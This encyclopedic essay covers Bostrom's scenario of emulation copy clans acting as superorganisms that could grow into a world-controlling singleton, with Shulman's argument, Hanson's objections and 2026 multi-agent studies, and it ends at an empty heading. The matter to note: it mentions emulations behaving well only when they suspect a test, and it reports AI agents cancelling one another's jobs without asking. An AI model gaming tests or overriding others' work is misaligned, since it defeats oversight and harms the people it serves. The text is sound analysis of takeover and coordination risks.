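# Bostrom's scenario of brain-emulation clans acting as superorganisms

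## Brain emulations, competing powers and the question Bostrom asks

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future economy in which most workers are computer programs that each reproduce a particular person's brain. Because programs are easy to copy, one talented person could become a workforce of millions. The copies in some of these workforces might care more about the group than about themselves, and even accept deletion when the group no longer needs them. Bostrom calls such a group a superorganism. He suggests that it would lose less to internal conflict than today's firms and governments do, and could therefore grow larger. If organizations can grow much larger than they do now, a world of many rival powers may eventually come under the control of one.

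### Emulations and the price of labour

A whole brain emulation (also called an "upload" or, in some of the later literature, an "em") is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how people might build one. Researchers would first learn to model the small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes in response to its neighbours. They would then take apart one person's brain, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the units are accurate enough, the program should respond to the world as the original person would have. Hanson compares this to porting software to a new machine, where the programmer has to know the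 language but need not understand the program. The economic argument does not depend on whether an emulation would feel anything, since an employer pays for what a worker does.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the three branches of work toward this goal: recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and simulating the result. In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). A fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, while a human has about 86 billion. In March of that year, the company Eon Systems had shown a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, but the replica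 cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

The economic consequences come from copying. A human worker takes fifteen to thirty years to raise and train, by Bostrom's reckoning, while a copy of a trained emulation is ready for work as soon as someone loads it. Take an emulated contract lawyer (the trade is Hanson's example, the figures here are invented) who earns $60 an hour and runs on a computer that rents for $1. A second copy would bring in $59 an hour more than it costs, so somebody makes one, and then a third. Every additional lawyer lowers the fee that the next client will pay, and every additional computer in use pushes up the rent. Write w(n) for the wage when n copies are at work and r(n) for the rent of the hardware that each of them needs. Copying pays as long as w(n) is greater than r(n), and it stops at the number of copies for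 which

w(n) = r(n).

At that point a lawyer earns only what it costs to keep her running. This wage is called Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until income falls to subsistence.

Most emulations need not agree to this. Hanson points out that a few willing ones are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep their wages up. A new copy doesn't need savings, because a lender can pay for its hardware and be repaid from its wages. The pay of contract lawyers, for example, then falls to roughly the lowest amount that any competent emulation will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers will be copies of that emulation. Employers would also select for character, because they would most often copy emulations that value life even when it is hard and will work for little.

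In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that incomes have risen over the past two hundred years, contrary to Malthus's prediction, because output grew faster than population. He attributes the slow population growth to rich countries, where people want few children, and to the long time human children take to arrive and grow up. Neither limit would apply to uploads. A population of uploads that wanted to multiply could double in days or less, and no economy could keep pace with that for long.

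Low wages do not make for a poor society. Total output would soar, and the owners of the machines would collect it. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom puts the share of income that now goes to capital at about 30 percent, the rest going to labour, and expects the share of capital to approach 100 percent once machines can replace workers entirely. Even a person with a modest pension fund could then become very rich. He illustrates what follows with a simple model of "clans", by which he means here any closed community with its own property. Some clans spend what they have and sink into the general poverty. Others invest but multiply without limit, until their own members are living at subsistence. A clan that multiplies more slowly than its capital grows can go on getting richer per head, unless someone redistributes its wealth. (In the argument about superorganisms the important groups are copy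 clans, made up of emulations of one original person.)

Bostrom assumes a fairly free market, with little regulation and strong property rights, and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. A government could keep wages up by rationing copying. Hanson doubted that such limits would last without a world government or a strong international agreement, since some country would eventually allow more copying.

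Wages that only cover running costs leave emulations no slack. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that in such a market, even a modest productivity advantage lets one line of emulations outbid its rivals for hardware, and rivals that live on their wages can then no longer pay to exist. A slightly less efficient human firm may survive for decades, but a less efficient line of emulations could vanish as fast as its competitors can make copies. So if self-sacrifice brings any net gain in productivity, even a small gain can determine which emulations make up the population.

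### One power or many

In a multipolar world, several powers compete and none can impose its will on the others. The world today is multipolar, and so is the emulation economy described above, in which firms, states and copy clans compete for hardware and customers.

The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allotment of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on others. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within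 reach. A singleton's inhabitants may still pursue goals as varied as those of the citizens of a liberal state.

Because this definition is broad, rival clans would form a singleton if they bound themselves by a treaty they could enforce, even if none had defeated the others. But a clan that supplied nine tenths of the world's labour would not be a singleton as long as some state or rebel faction could still threaten its position. Bostrom therefore needs a separate argument that market share would lead to supremacy.

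Organizations fall between the single copy and the world order in scale, and the agency problem in large part limits their size. This problem is the loss that an organization suffers because its members' interests differ from its own. For example, a sales manager damages the firm's reputation while chasing a bonus, or a department head hires people he does not need because a large department looks important. Organizations respond with supervisors, audits and incentive pay, but these cost money, and the supervisors have their own interests too. If such losses mount as an organization grows, they reduce the benefit of its scale economies, the gains in output per unit of input that come from being larger, and at some size further growth is no longer worthwhile.

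Bostrom reasons that workers wholly devoted to a common goal, like the cells of a body or the ants of a colony, need far less supervision. If this reduces the losses that come with size, an organization can grow larger before further growth stops being worthwhile. Hanson and Shulman disagree about how much larger.

### The place of the passage in chapter 11

Much of *Superintelligence* concerns a single machine intelligence that gains a decisive lead and uses it to take control. Chapter 11 considers a multipolar outcome, in which nobody gets such a lead. Bostrom is interested in this outcome because some people hope that a society of many machine intelligences would keep each of them in check, and because it might come about without anyone planning it. He warns at the outset that the resulting competitive society is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting".

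Most of the chapter deals with whether such a world would be attractive. Bostrom begins with wages and capital, comparing human workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He then considers the working lives of emulations, many of which might exist for a single subjective day before their employer replaced them with a fresh copy. He leaves open whether they would be happy, and whether the minds that win such a competition would even be conscious in the long run. He sees no reason to trust that competition will preserve what humans value.

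He then asks whether the arrangement would last, under the heading "Post-transition formation of a singleton?". The transition is the arrival of machine intelligence that can replace human labour, so the question concerns a world that still has several powers afterwards. He considers three routes to a singleton, each in its own section. In "A second transition", a later technological leap gives one power a lead the others cannot close. "Superorganisms and scale economies", about two pages long, contains the scenario of the emulation clans. In "Unification by treaty", rivals make agreements that they might by then be able to enforce. The routes are independent, so a reader could reject the superorganism scenario and still expect a singleton by one of the other two.

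Bostrom says a full treatment of what determines the scale of political integration would fill a volume, and he only briefly mentions a couple of factors. He grants that machine intelligence might break large units up instead of joining them. He concludes that the growth of organizations is one factor that could make a singleton easier to reach, but attaches no probability to this. *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a guide for an online reading group on the book, similarly cautions that the little space the book gives to multipolar outcomes probably does not reflect any wider agreement that a singleton is the more likely or more important case.

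Bostrom also suggests that uncertainty itself may be a reason to give a singleton more credence, since machine intelligence would change so many of the military, financial and cultural conditions affecting the size of firms and states that the outcome becomes harder to predict. This is reasonable for someone who began by thinking a singleton very improbable, because such broad change has more room to raise a small probability than to lower it. The argument is much weaker for someone who began near even odds, because the same changes might just as well break up large states. Bostrom did not start from a low estimate himself, having written in his 2005 essay that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have been merging into larger units since the hunter-gatherer band. That opinion covers every route to a singleton over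 an unlimited time and is not a forecast about emulation clans.

### From Hanson's uploads to *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 1994 article already contained several pieces of the scenario. He remarked that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He also expected evolution to favour uploads who do not much mind the end of a copy, and who think of it as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much. But he drew conclusions about wages and values, not power. He treated an army of backed-up soldiers as another example of cheap labour, and saw no clear military consequences beyond the general dangers of rapid change.

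Bostrom had a different worry about uploads. His 2004 paper describes how competition among freely copied minds might eliminate leisure, play and even consciousness. It argues that only a singleton could restrain this process, because any lesser power that protected these things would fall behind rivals that did not. He says explicitly that he is not claiming this will happen. He also briefly imagines agents who use mind-scanning and control over motivation to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, which is close to the mechanism the superorganism depends on. In 2006, a journal published his essay devoted to the singleton.

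Shulman combined ideas from Hanson and Bostrom. He presented the argument at Oxford on 27 January 2010, in a seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and his paper is also dated 2010. He took the economics of copying from Hanson, along with the comparison between a deleted copy and a night of drinking that leaves no memory. The singleton and the fear of unrestrained competition came from Bostrom. Shulman added the argument that selection would favour groups of copies willing to die for the group, and that such groups would make a singleton easier to form than one might expect. He called the paper a very brief sketch. The seminar's title shows that he had artificial intelligence in mind from the beginning, although the paper discusses only emulations.

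Hanson replied to Shulman's paper in a long blog post in October 2011, after someone complained on LessWrong that he kept writing about the economics of uploads without mentioning it. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) doubts that shared values are worth maintaining and thinks that contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains. These are his best-known objections to the idea, and people who discuss chapter 11 can easily mistake them for a review of it, but they respond to Shulman and appeared about three years before *Superintelligence*. Bostrom credits Shulman with the argument but restates it more broadly. In his version, a superorganism is a group whose members are completely committed to a common goal, and descent from one original is only one way to get that commitment. An objection to clans of identical copies may therefore not apply to all of Bostrom's version.

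By then, Hanson was working on his own book. *Superintelligence 18* (2015), from the same reading group, told readers they could ask him for an early draft. The book was published in 2016 as *The Age of Em*. Copy clans appear throughout it, competing with one another in an economy that no single clan controls.

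## How copies could act as one agent and outproduce human organizations

Bostrom's case, in the "Superorganisms and scale economies" section of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, rests on the idea that digital workers might largely escape the agency problem. He does not work out the economics, and most of the detail on how the copies would operate comes from Shulman's paper.

### What keeps organizations small

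Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) consider why no company employs tens of millions of people if size is such an advantage. Bostrom cites their article, *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, in a note to chapter 5.

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, describe the trade-off with a simple model. A team of n workers divides up the tasks that go into a product. In a larger team each worker handles fewer tasks and gets better at them, so output per worker rises. But it also costs more to coordinate a larger number of specialists. Net output per worker is

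y(n) = B(n) − C(n),

where B(n) is what each worker produces with that degree of specialization and C(n) is the coordination cost per worker. The team should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B. If C did not rise with n, the team could go on growing until it included everyone in the market.

Some of what Becker and Murphy call coordination costs come from clashing interests. Workers have more reason to shirk when they receive a smaller share of the output, and a specialist whose task is essential can refuse to do it until the team offers a better deal. Others come from poor communication, as when one specialist misunderstands what another needs. Workers who all wanted the same thing would have no reason to shirk or to hold out for a better deal, but they would still have to find out what the others were doing.

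Economists study that remaining problem separately, in team theory, which Garicano and Prat (2011) survey in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*. Team theory deals with groups whose members share one objective but have different information. Every member wants to maximize the same payoff ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x is the state of the world and aᵢ is member i's action, but member i has to act on only a signal yᵢ that depends on x. Such a team can do much worse than a fully informed one, even though none of its members is selfish. Members can share what they know, but talking, writing, reading and thinking take time and energy.

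### What a common goal removes

Bostrom then argues that emulations wholly altruistic toward their fellow copies would cooperate without elaborate incentive schemes. They would need less supervision, work long hours for little pay, and avoid office politics.

Bostrom makes a similar point about artificial intelligence in chapter 5, in the section "Will the frontrunner get a decisive strategic advantage?". The modules of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so the system could avoid a sizeable part of the inefficiency that agency problems cause in human enterprises. Secrets would also be easier to keep, since there would be no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire away or bribe.

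Emulations are a harder case, because each copy is a whole person with personal wishes. Bostrom warns in a note to chapter 11 that copying alone does not produce a common goal. If Bob is selfish, his copy is selfish too, but on his own behalf, so the two could quarrel over money as strangers would. To build a superorganism, someone must therefore be able to make several agents that want the same outcome. Bostrom calls this a partial solution to the control problem, his name for the problem of ensuring that a machine intelligence does what its makers intend. It is partial because the makers only need to be able to give the agents some substantial goal in common, not any goal they like.

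Family firms give some idea of what a supply of trusted workers might be worth. Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2020) report in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* that most firms in developing countries rely on relatives and do not hire outside managers. An owner who trusts only relatives will eventually run out of them, while a clan could copy a trusted manager for every new branch. In the published version, Akcigit and colleagues estimate that inefficient delegation accounts for 11 percent of the difference in income per person between the United States and India and helps keep Indian firms small. This supports Bostrom's claim that trust affects the size of organizations, although disloyal managers may be only part of what makes delegation inefficient.

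A clan descended from one person would have a narrower range of abilities than a firm that can hire anyone. Bostrom replies that the clan could start with someone talented in many fields and train one copy as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer. Becker and Murphy's model gives this reply some support, since they assume all workers start out identical and become different through specialization. They consider differences from training far more important than differences people are born with. But training would not give the copies different talents, and Bostrom grants that a clan might need more than one original for the greatest diversity. He adds in a note that the balance would depend on the work and on how capable the best available emulation is at everything.

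Copies that see the world alike may also be better suited to some kinds of work than others, such as serving as an army rather than a research laboratory. Garicano and Prat report Prat's 2002 finding that when one member's action is worth more if the others act in the same way, a team does best with members who get their information from the same kind of source. When members' actions can substitute for one another, a mixed team does better. Armies, for example, often train everyone in the same schools, while innovative businesses look for people with different backgrounds.

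### What self-sacrifice adds

According to Bostrom, a willingness to die for the group matters most if the law forbids deleting an emulation without its consent. A firm whose emulations insisted on staying alive would have to pay for their upkeep indefinitely, even after their skills became obsolete. A clan whose members deleted themselves when the work ran out could adjust its numbers to demand. It could also try many variations of a worker and keep only the most productive. If the law allowed involuntary deletion, every employer could do the same and the clan would lose much of its advantage, though it would still not have to overcome resistance from workers who did not want to die.

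People work much better at some times than at others, depending on fatigue, distraction and boredom, and Shulman describes how a clan could take advantage of this. It could save an emulation's state regularly and choose the state in which it worked best. For each short task, the clan would start a copy from that state, let it finish, and then delete it to free the computer for another copy. For a longer job, an emulation could first study the necessary material. The clan would then save it again and use copies of this new state for the separate parts of the job.

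Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. That is plausible even if peak performance is not much better than average. To use invented figures, if an ordinary emulation works ten hours a day at 80 percent of its peak and spends the rest of the day resting or sleeping on rented hardware, it does the equivalent of eight peak hours of work. A succession of fresh copies on the same machine would do twenty-four peak hours of work a day, three times as much. Most of the gain comes from not having to simulate rest. The method suits some jobs better than others, as Bostrom notes in the section "Voluntary slavery, casual death". A trained shop assistant may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but nobody could write a book if they forgot the previous day's work every morning.

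Shulman expects even more from training. A clan could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways and test the results. It would use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest to make room for new trials. It could also experiment on the emulation software, imitating the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. While starting from a peak state raises output once, improvements from training could accumulate over many generations. Some would work only on the emulation the clan had experimented on. These would add to the clan's lead, because a rival could not use them even if it learned how they worked.

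The same experiments could produce loyal workers. Shulman suggests putting copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and examining their software directly while they respond. Every copy made from that saved state would begin with the motives the testers had found. Experience might gradually change a copy's motives, so the clan would delete each copy after a limited time and start a fresh one. The clan could then run any number of copies whose aims stayed the same and who could cooperate even where no law compelled them to.

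Bostrom adds in another note to chapter 11 that testing emulations would have limits. Testers could repeatedly start an emulation from the same state and expose it to a different temptation each time, which would tell them a lot about how it behaves from that state. The results would become a less reliable guide as its mind changed. A clever emulation might also suspect a test and behave well for that reason. A clan would therefore have to choose between reliability and experience, since a copy that runs for only an hour has little time to become disloyal but also learns very little. If the clan saved an experienced copy as a new template, it would have to test that version again.

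Shared loyalty could also help a clan make money from its improvements. An inventor who trains a better worker earns little if the worker then multiplies freely, because the extra copies drive down the wage. Take the emulated contract lawyer again, whose computer rents for $1 an hour, and suppose that a new kind of training has made her clan the only supplier of a valuable service. Suppose also that when n copies are at work, each can charge

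w(n) = 60 − n/1,000

dollars an hour (another invented figure). If the copies multiply without restraint, they stop at 59,000, when the fee has fallen to $1 and leaves nothing to pay for the training. If the clan stops at 29,500 copies, each charges $30.50, and together they make a profit of about $870,000 an hour.

Any one of these lawyers could earn more for herself by secretly selling additional copies. Software companies rely on patents and copyright to prevent this sort of thing. Shulman expects piracy of emulations to be much more tempting than piracy of software is now, because labour is a much larger part of what businesses pay for. Members of a superorganism would hold back without a court order because they would want the clan to have the profit. (Hanson's objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts could do the same work applies here too.)

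### Why a copy might accept deletion

All of this requires emulations prepared to die in enormous numbers. Shulman argues that many beliefs and values could lead a person to accept this, and that some people already hold them.

The copy might not regard deletion as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as having an earlier person's memories and intentions, or an overlapping chain of such connections, and that personal identity does not matter in itself. For an emulation that agreed, deletion could resemble Hanson's forgotten party, provided that a copy from the night before carried on.

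Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. The duplicate continues from the moment the original ended, whereas a deleted worker leaves behind only copies of the same ancestor that never had the worker's latest experiences. Shulman acknowledges this difference and takes the survey only as a sign that people are willing to adopt broad views of survival.

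Other emulations might regard deletion as death and accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts by their consequences might likewise agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more good. Employers would probably choose to emulate people who had useful skills and some mixture of these beliefs and values.

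Shulman's third reason applies even to someone who cares only about her own future selves. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about what happens to each. Later, B will be able to give up one hour of running time so that C gains ten. A would want B to do this, but if B has ordinary human self-interest, B will refuse, because by then C is someone else. A therefore has a reason to change her own motives before the copying, so that B and C will care about each other as much as about themselves.

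This provides a way around Bostrom's difficulty with selfish Bob, who might choose in advance to have unselfish copies. For this to work, Bob must already care about his future copies and have a reliable way to alter his motives. Shulman expects the training experiments to provide one, but a person's loyalties may be harder to change than their skills.

### How a modest advantage becomes dominance

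At Malthusian wages, even a 3 percent productivity advantage could be enough for a clan to displace ordinary emulations. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $1.00 an hour and spends all of it on its computer, while each member of a clan does 3 percent more work on the same machine and earns $1.03. The clan makes more copies and outbids the ordinary emulation for computers to run them on. As the clan grows, its additional output also lowers the price of the work, which reduces the ordinary emulation's income, and this continues until the clan has the machines.

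The clan's margin would shrink along the way, and competition from other clans with similar methods might eliminate it. Those clans would also be superorganisms, so Shulman expects superorganisms of one sort or another to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. The prediction applies to emulations that depend on wages. An emulation with enough capital could pay the higher rent from its savings and survive until they ran out.

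A government could also forbid the practices that give clans their advantage. Shulman shares Hanson's doubt that one country's limits would last, and adds that the economy might double every few weeks. If one country doubled its output every four weeks and a stricter country every five, the first country's economy would grow about six times as much in a year. The stricter country might then abandon its rules or lose the ability to defend them. Shulman's discussion of how a singleton might form considers how superorganisms might fight such a rival, or jointly inspect one another to enforce a treaty.

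### How much larger a clan could grow

A clan that wins in the market may still not be very large. How large it can become depends on how much of an organization's coordination cost comes from clashing interests, because a common goal removes only that part. A made-up example with the same form as Becker and Murphy's model shows how much difference this makes. Let output per worker be

n^0.1 − 0.01 · d · n^0.5,

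where n is the number of workers and d is the share of the coordination cost that remains. An ordinary firm has d = 1. If clashing interests cause 90 percent of its coordination cost, a clan that eliminates them has d = 0.1. To find the best size, set the derivative with respect to n equal to zero:

0.1 · n^−0.9 = 0.005 · d · n^−0.5, so n = (20/d)^2.5.

| Share of coordination cost due to clashing interests | d for the clan | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
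|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as the ordinary firm) | 1 | about 1,790 | 1.69 |
| 10 percent | 0.9 | about 2,330 | 1.74 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | about 10,100 | 2.01 |
| 90 percent | 0.1 | about 566,000 | 3.01 |

If clashing interests cause 90 percent of the coordination cost, the clan's best size is more than 300 times that of the ordinary firm. If they cause a tenth, it is only about 30 percent larger. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the assumed exponents. If coordination cost per worker rose in proportion to n instead of its square root, the same 90 percent reduction would make the best size only about thirteen times as large. Under either assumption, though, a clan whose main difficulty was communication would not grow much larger than an ordinary firm.

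There is little evidence on how real firms divide between these cases. Canbäck and colleagues tested the economist Oliver Williamson's view that firm size is limited by alienated workers, managers insulated from the people they answer to, weak incentives and distorted communication. Among 784 large American manufacturers, firms with more insulated managers grew more slowly, and those with weaker incentives made less profit. Distorted communication had no statistically significant effect on growth or profit. These findings lend some support to Bostrom's scenario, because insulated managers and weak incentives are largely problems of clashing interests.

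However, the measurements are indirect, because the researchers judged how insulated managers were partly by the company's age and its leaders' tenure. An old company may be slow for reasons unrelated to selfishness. Distorted communication also tracked firm size more closely than the other three problems did. It might have little effect on a manufacturer with 50,000 employees but still become the main obstacle for a clan of several million.

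If communication is the main obstacle, clans could outcompete ordinary firms and still leave the world as multipolar as before. In the example, a clan that removes only a tenth of the coordination cost produces about 3 percent more per worker than an ordinary firm. At Malthusian wages, that could be enough to drive every ordinary firm out of the market. Many clans would take their place, each about a third larger than the firm it replaced.

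## Hanson's objections and his rival picture of copy clans

Hanson (2016) also expects the copies of a few people to do most of the world's work. In *The Age of Em*, he predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive copy clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". Members of a clan trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, so the clan can raise money, accept legal liability, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a unit. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, about as much as Shulman hopes to gain from fresh copies, but the employer loses whatever the copy could have learned from the job.

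Hanson agrees that firms would be larger and better managed than today's, but he disagrees with Bostrom about who would work in them. In *The Age of Em*, a firm hires from many clans, which build reputations with firms and buy stakes in them. The members of a work team tend to be alike in features such as age but differ in what they know and how they think. When a mix of workers does well, the employer copies the whole team. An accountant from one clan and an engineer from another then start life together, spend most of their free time together, and end or retire together. They take their clan for granted and identify more with their job and team. Hanson suggests that clans might get on better if their members avoided meeting.

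Clan loyalty causes problems for such a firm, because a John has a reason to hire other Johns and to be lenient when he checks their work. Hanson expects this nepotism to cause more trouble than family nepotism does now, so firms would need strong policies to suppress it. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to fight over firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. This is an argument for Bostrom's side, because a firm staffed entirely by Johns would avoid these problems.

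### Shared values and coordinated action

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. He points out that successful species and organizations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. For example, a brain is better integrated than a family, and a firm is better integrated than a nation. He concludes that value-sharing groups might be somewhat larger than today's organizations, but doubts they would reach world scale.

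Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, complained that Hanson had never listed the other obstacles to coordination and had not answered when asked. In a discussion under Dai (2019), *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested one. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the company's plan was too big and complex to understand, even for people who wanted it to succeed. Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who looked for the rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were the larger problem. But if the divisions rarely need to coordinate, combining them also brings less advantage.

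Researchers can already study teams of copies, because many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can run on the same language model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave every agent in a team the same model and a shared goal. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

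With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models used, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five points or less for the other two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss dying patients, or to try to fix it once they had noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but teams did about as well as a single agent when one programmer had authority over safety and the manager wrote down the safety requirements. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion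 of responsibility explained them less well.

So Hanson is right that copies with a common goal can fail together. But the remedy was to give one copy a different job, and a clan could do that as easily as a mixed firm.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used 77 scenarios to compare teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single agent that served everyone. The agents in a team appear to have been copies of one model, since the results are reported model by model. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Even when the agents could message each other, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved only 30 percent of the best possible result, against 64 percent for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12 and 32 percent. In teams of four, 66 percent of the Sonnet 5 agents took any action,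 compared with only 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without asking.

These agents were like Bostrom's selfish Bob and his copy, who are identical but want different things. A leader helped here too. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others and told it to create as much value as possible, Claude teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent.

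Neither study tested emulations, and neither compared a team of copies with a team built from different models. That comparison would be closer to the contest between a clan and a mixed firm.

### Specialists and copies

Hanson's strongest objection is that a clan would make poor use of learning and talent. A clan that relies on brief copies, as Shulman proposes, loses whatever they learn on the job. If it lets copies live longer, one working as an accountant and another as an engineer will each adapt to their own work, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. The emulation that is best on average across tasks may also be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task.

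Some figures Hanson gives elsewhere let us estimate how much this matters. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias with draft text for the paperback of his book, he assumes that productivity varies between people as wages do today. The best of 10 billion people at a task is then about 6.4 standard deviations above average, four to five times as productive as the median person, and just over 3 percent more productive than the second best. These numbers imply that someone z standard deviations above average produces roughly e^(0.235z) times as much as the median person.

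Now let a mixed firm fill every job with the best emulation for it, while a clan fills them all with copies of one person. If the clan's loyalty raises its output per worker by a fraction g, it can keep up as long as that person's ability in each job is at least

z = 6.4 − ln(1 + g)/0.235.

In the earlier example of the firm and the clan, eliminating half of the coordination cost raised output per worker by 19 percent. The original would then have to be about 5.7 standard deviations above average at everything, a level reached by roughly one person in 130 million in any given job. Eliminating 90 percent of the cost raised output by 78 percent, which lowers the requirement to a level reached by about one person in 25,000. Someone that good at accounting, engineering and law would still be rare, but the clan needs only one such person to copy.

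This probably overstates the clan's disadvantage, since some of today's wage differences come from training, which a clan can give its copies. Bostrom's definition also allows a group with a dozen originals who share a goal, and such a group would avoid most of the problem.

Dai accepts the objection for emulations. An organization can either give each task to the emulation that is best at it, and end up with workers whose values differ, or copy every worker from one original and lose some productivity. Dai thinks AI copies could probably escape this dilemma by specializing in different fields while keeping the same values, so AI superorganisms could grow larger than those made of emulations. He adds that better coordination methods might let emulation superorganisms grow nearly as large.

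AI copies might also be able to share what they have learned. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies and then absorbs their knowledge, either from summaries or through direct changes to its own network. Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that automated firms will work roughly this way, and says he is not thinking of emulations. Merging two emulations, unlike copying one, would require understanding how a brain stores a skill.

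Minds that think alike can also get in each other's way by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a test of this. Each group of nine agents could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested resource A and at least two requested resource B. The researchers showed every agent in some groups the same random number and gave each agent in other groups a different one. About as many agents chose A with different numbers (158 of 216) as with a shared number (160), but the different numbers made choices vary within groups, and nine of the 24 groups that received them completed every job. A clan could vary its copies' choices just as easily, but random numbers would not give it a better engineer.

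### How far minds can be edited

Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. He doubts that anyone could separate values so cleanly from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. This is a good objection to any plan for installing loyalty in a working emulation. Shulman's main method avoids it because people can test a whole emulation without locating its values, though the copies lose their experience.

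Hanson also argues that evolution has long adapted human minds to loyal teams. If people could be more loyal without losing other abilities, they probably would be already, so a clan that demanded more loyalty might have to accept less agile minds. However, evolution also favored people who took advantage of their teammates, since those teammates carried different genes. Copies in a clan would not face that pressure in the same way, so they may be able to become somewhat more loyal while losing little agility.

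The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks Hanson greatly underestimates what engineers could do to an emulated mind. In *The Age of Em*, brains remain poorly understood and allow only a limited set of "tweaks". Alexander objects in *Book Review* (2016), published on Slate Star Codex, that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one subject and restore any copy they damaged. They could reproduce a stimulant's effect in one part of the brain without its side effects elsewhere. An employer might even control a worker's reward centre so that the worker only ever wanted to think about the task. Alexander expects emulations to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", and complains that Hanson's still fall in love and go on vacation.

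In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the habits Alexander would remove are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind sometimes notices a problem nobody assigned it. Workers who attend to their social relations often do better than those who attend only to their tasks, and love and sex can help people form and maintain those relations. Hanson argues that competition would therefore repair and adapt these parts of the mind before discarding them, though he offers no assurance of this beyond the early period his book describes.

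Hanson's examples are more convincing for managers and researchers than for spurs, the copies a clan makes for short tasks. A copy that spends an hour checking a contract and then ends has little use for love affairs or office politics. A clan could keep a complete person as its template and apply Alexander's changes only to its spurs.

Powerful editing would make superorganisms easier to build, but it would weaken the case for clans in particular. If a firm could make any emulation loyal to it, it could use the best accountant from one clan and the best engineer from another. Common descent matters most when engineers can copy a loyal mind but cannot create one on demand.

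### Contracts made before copying

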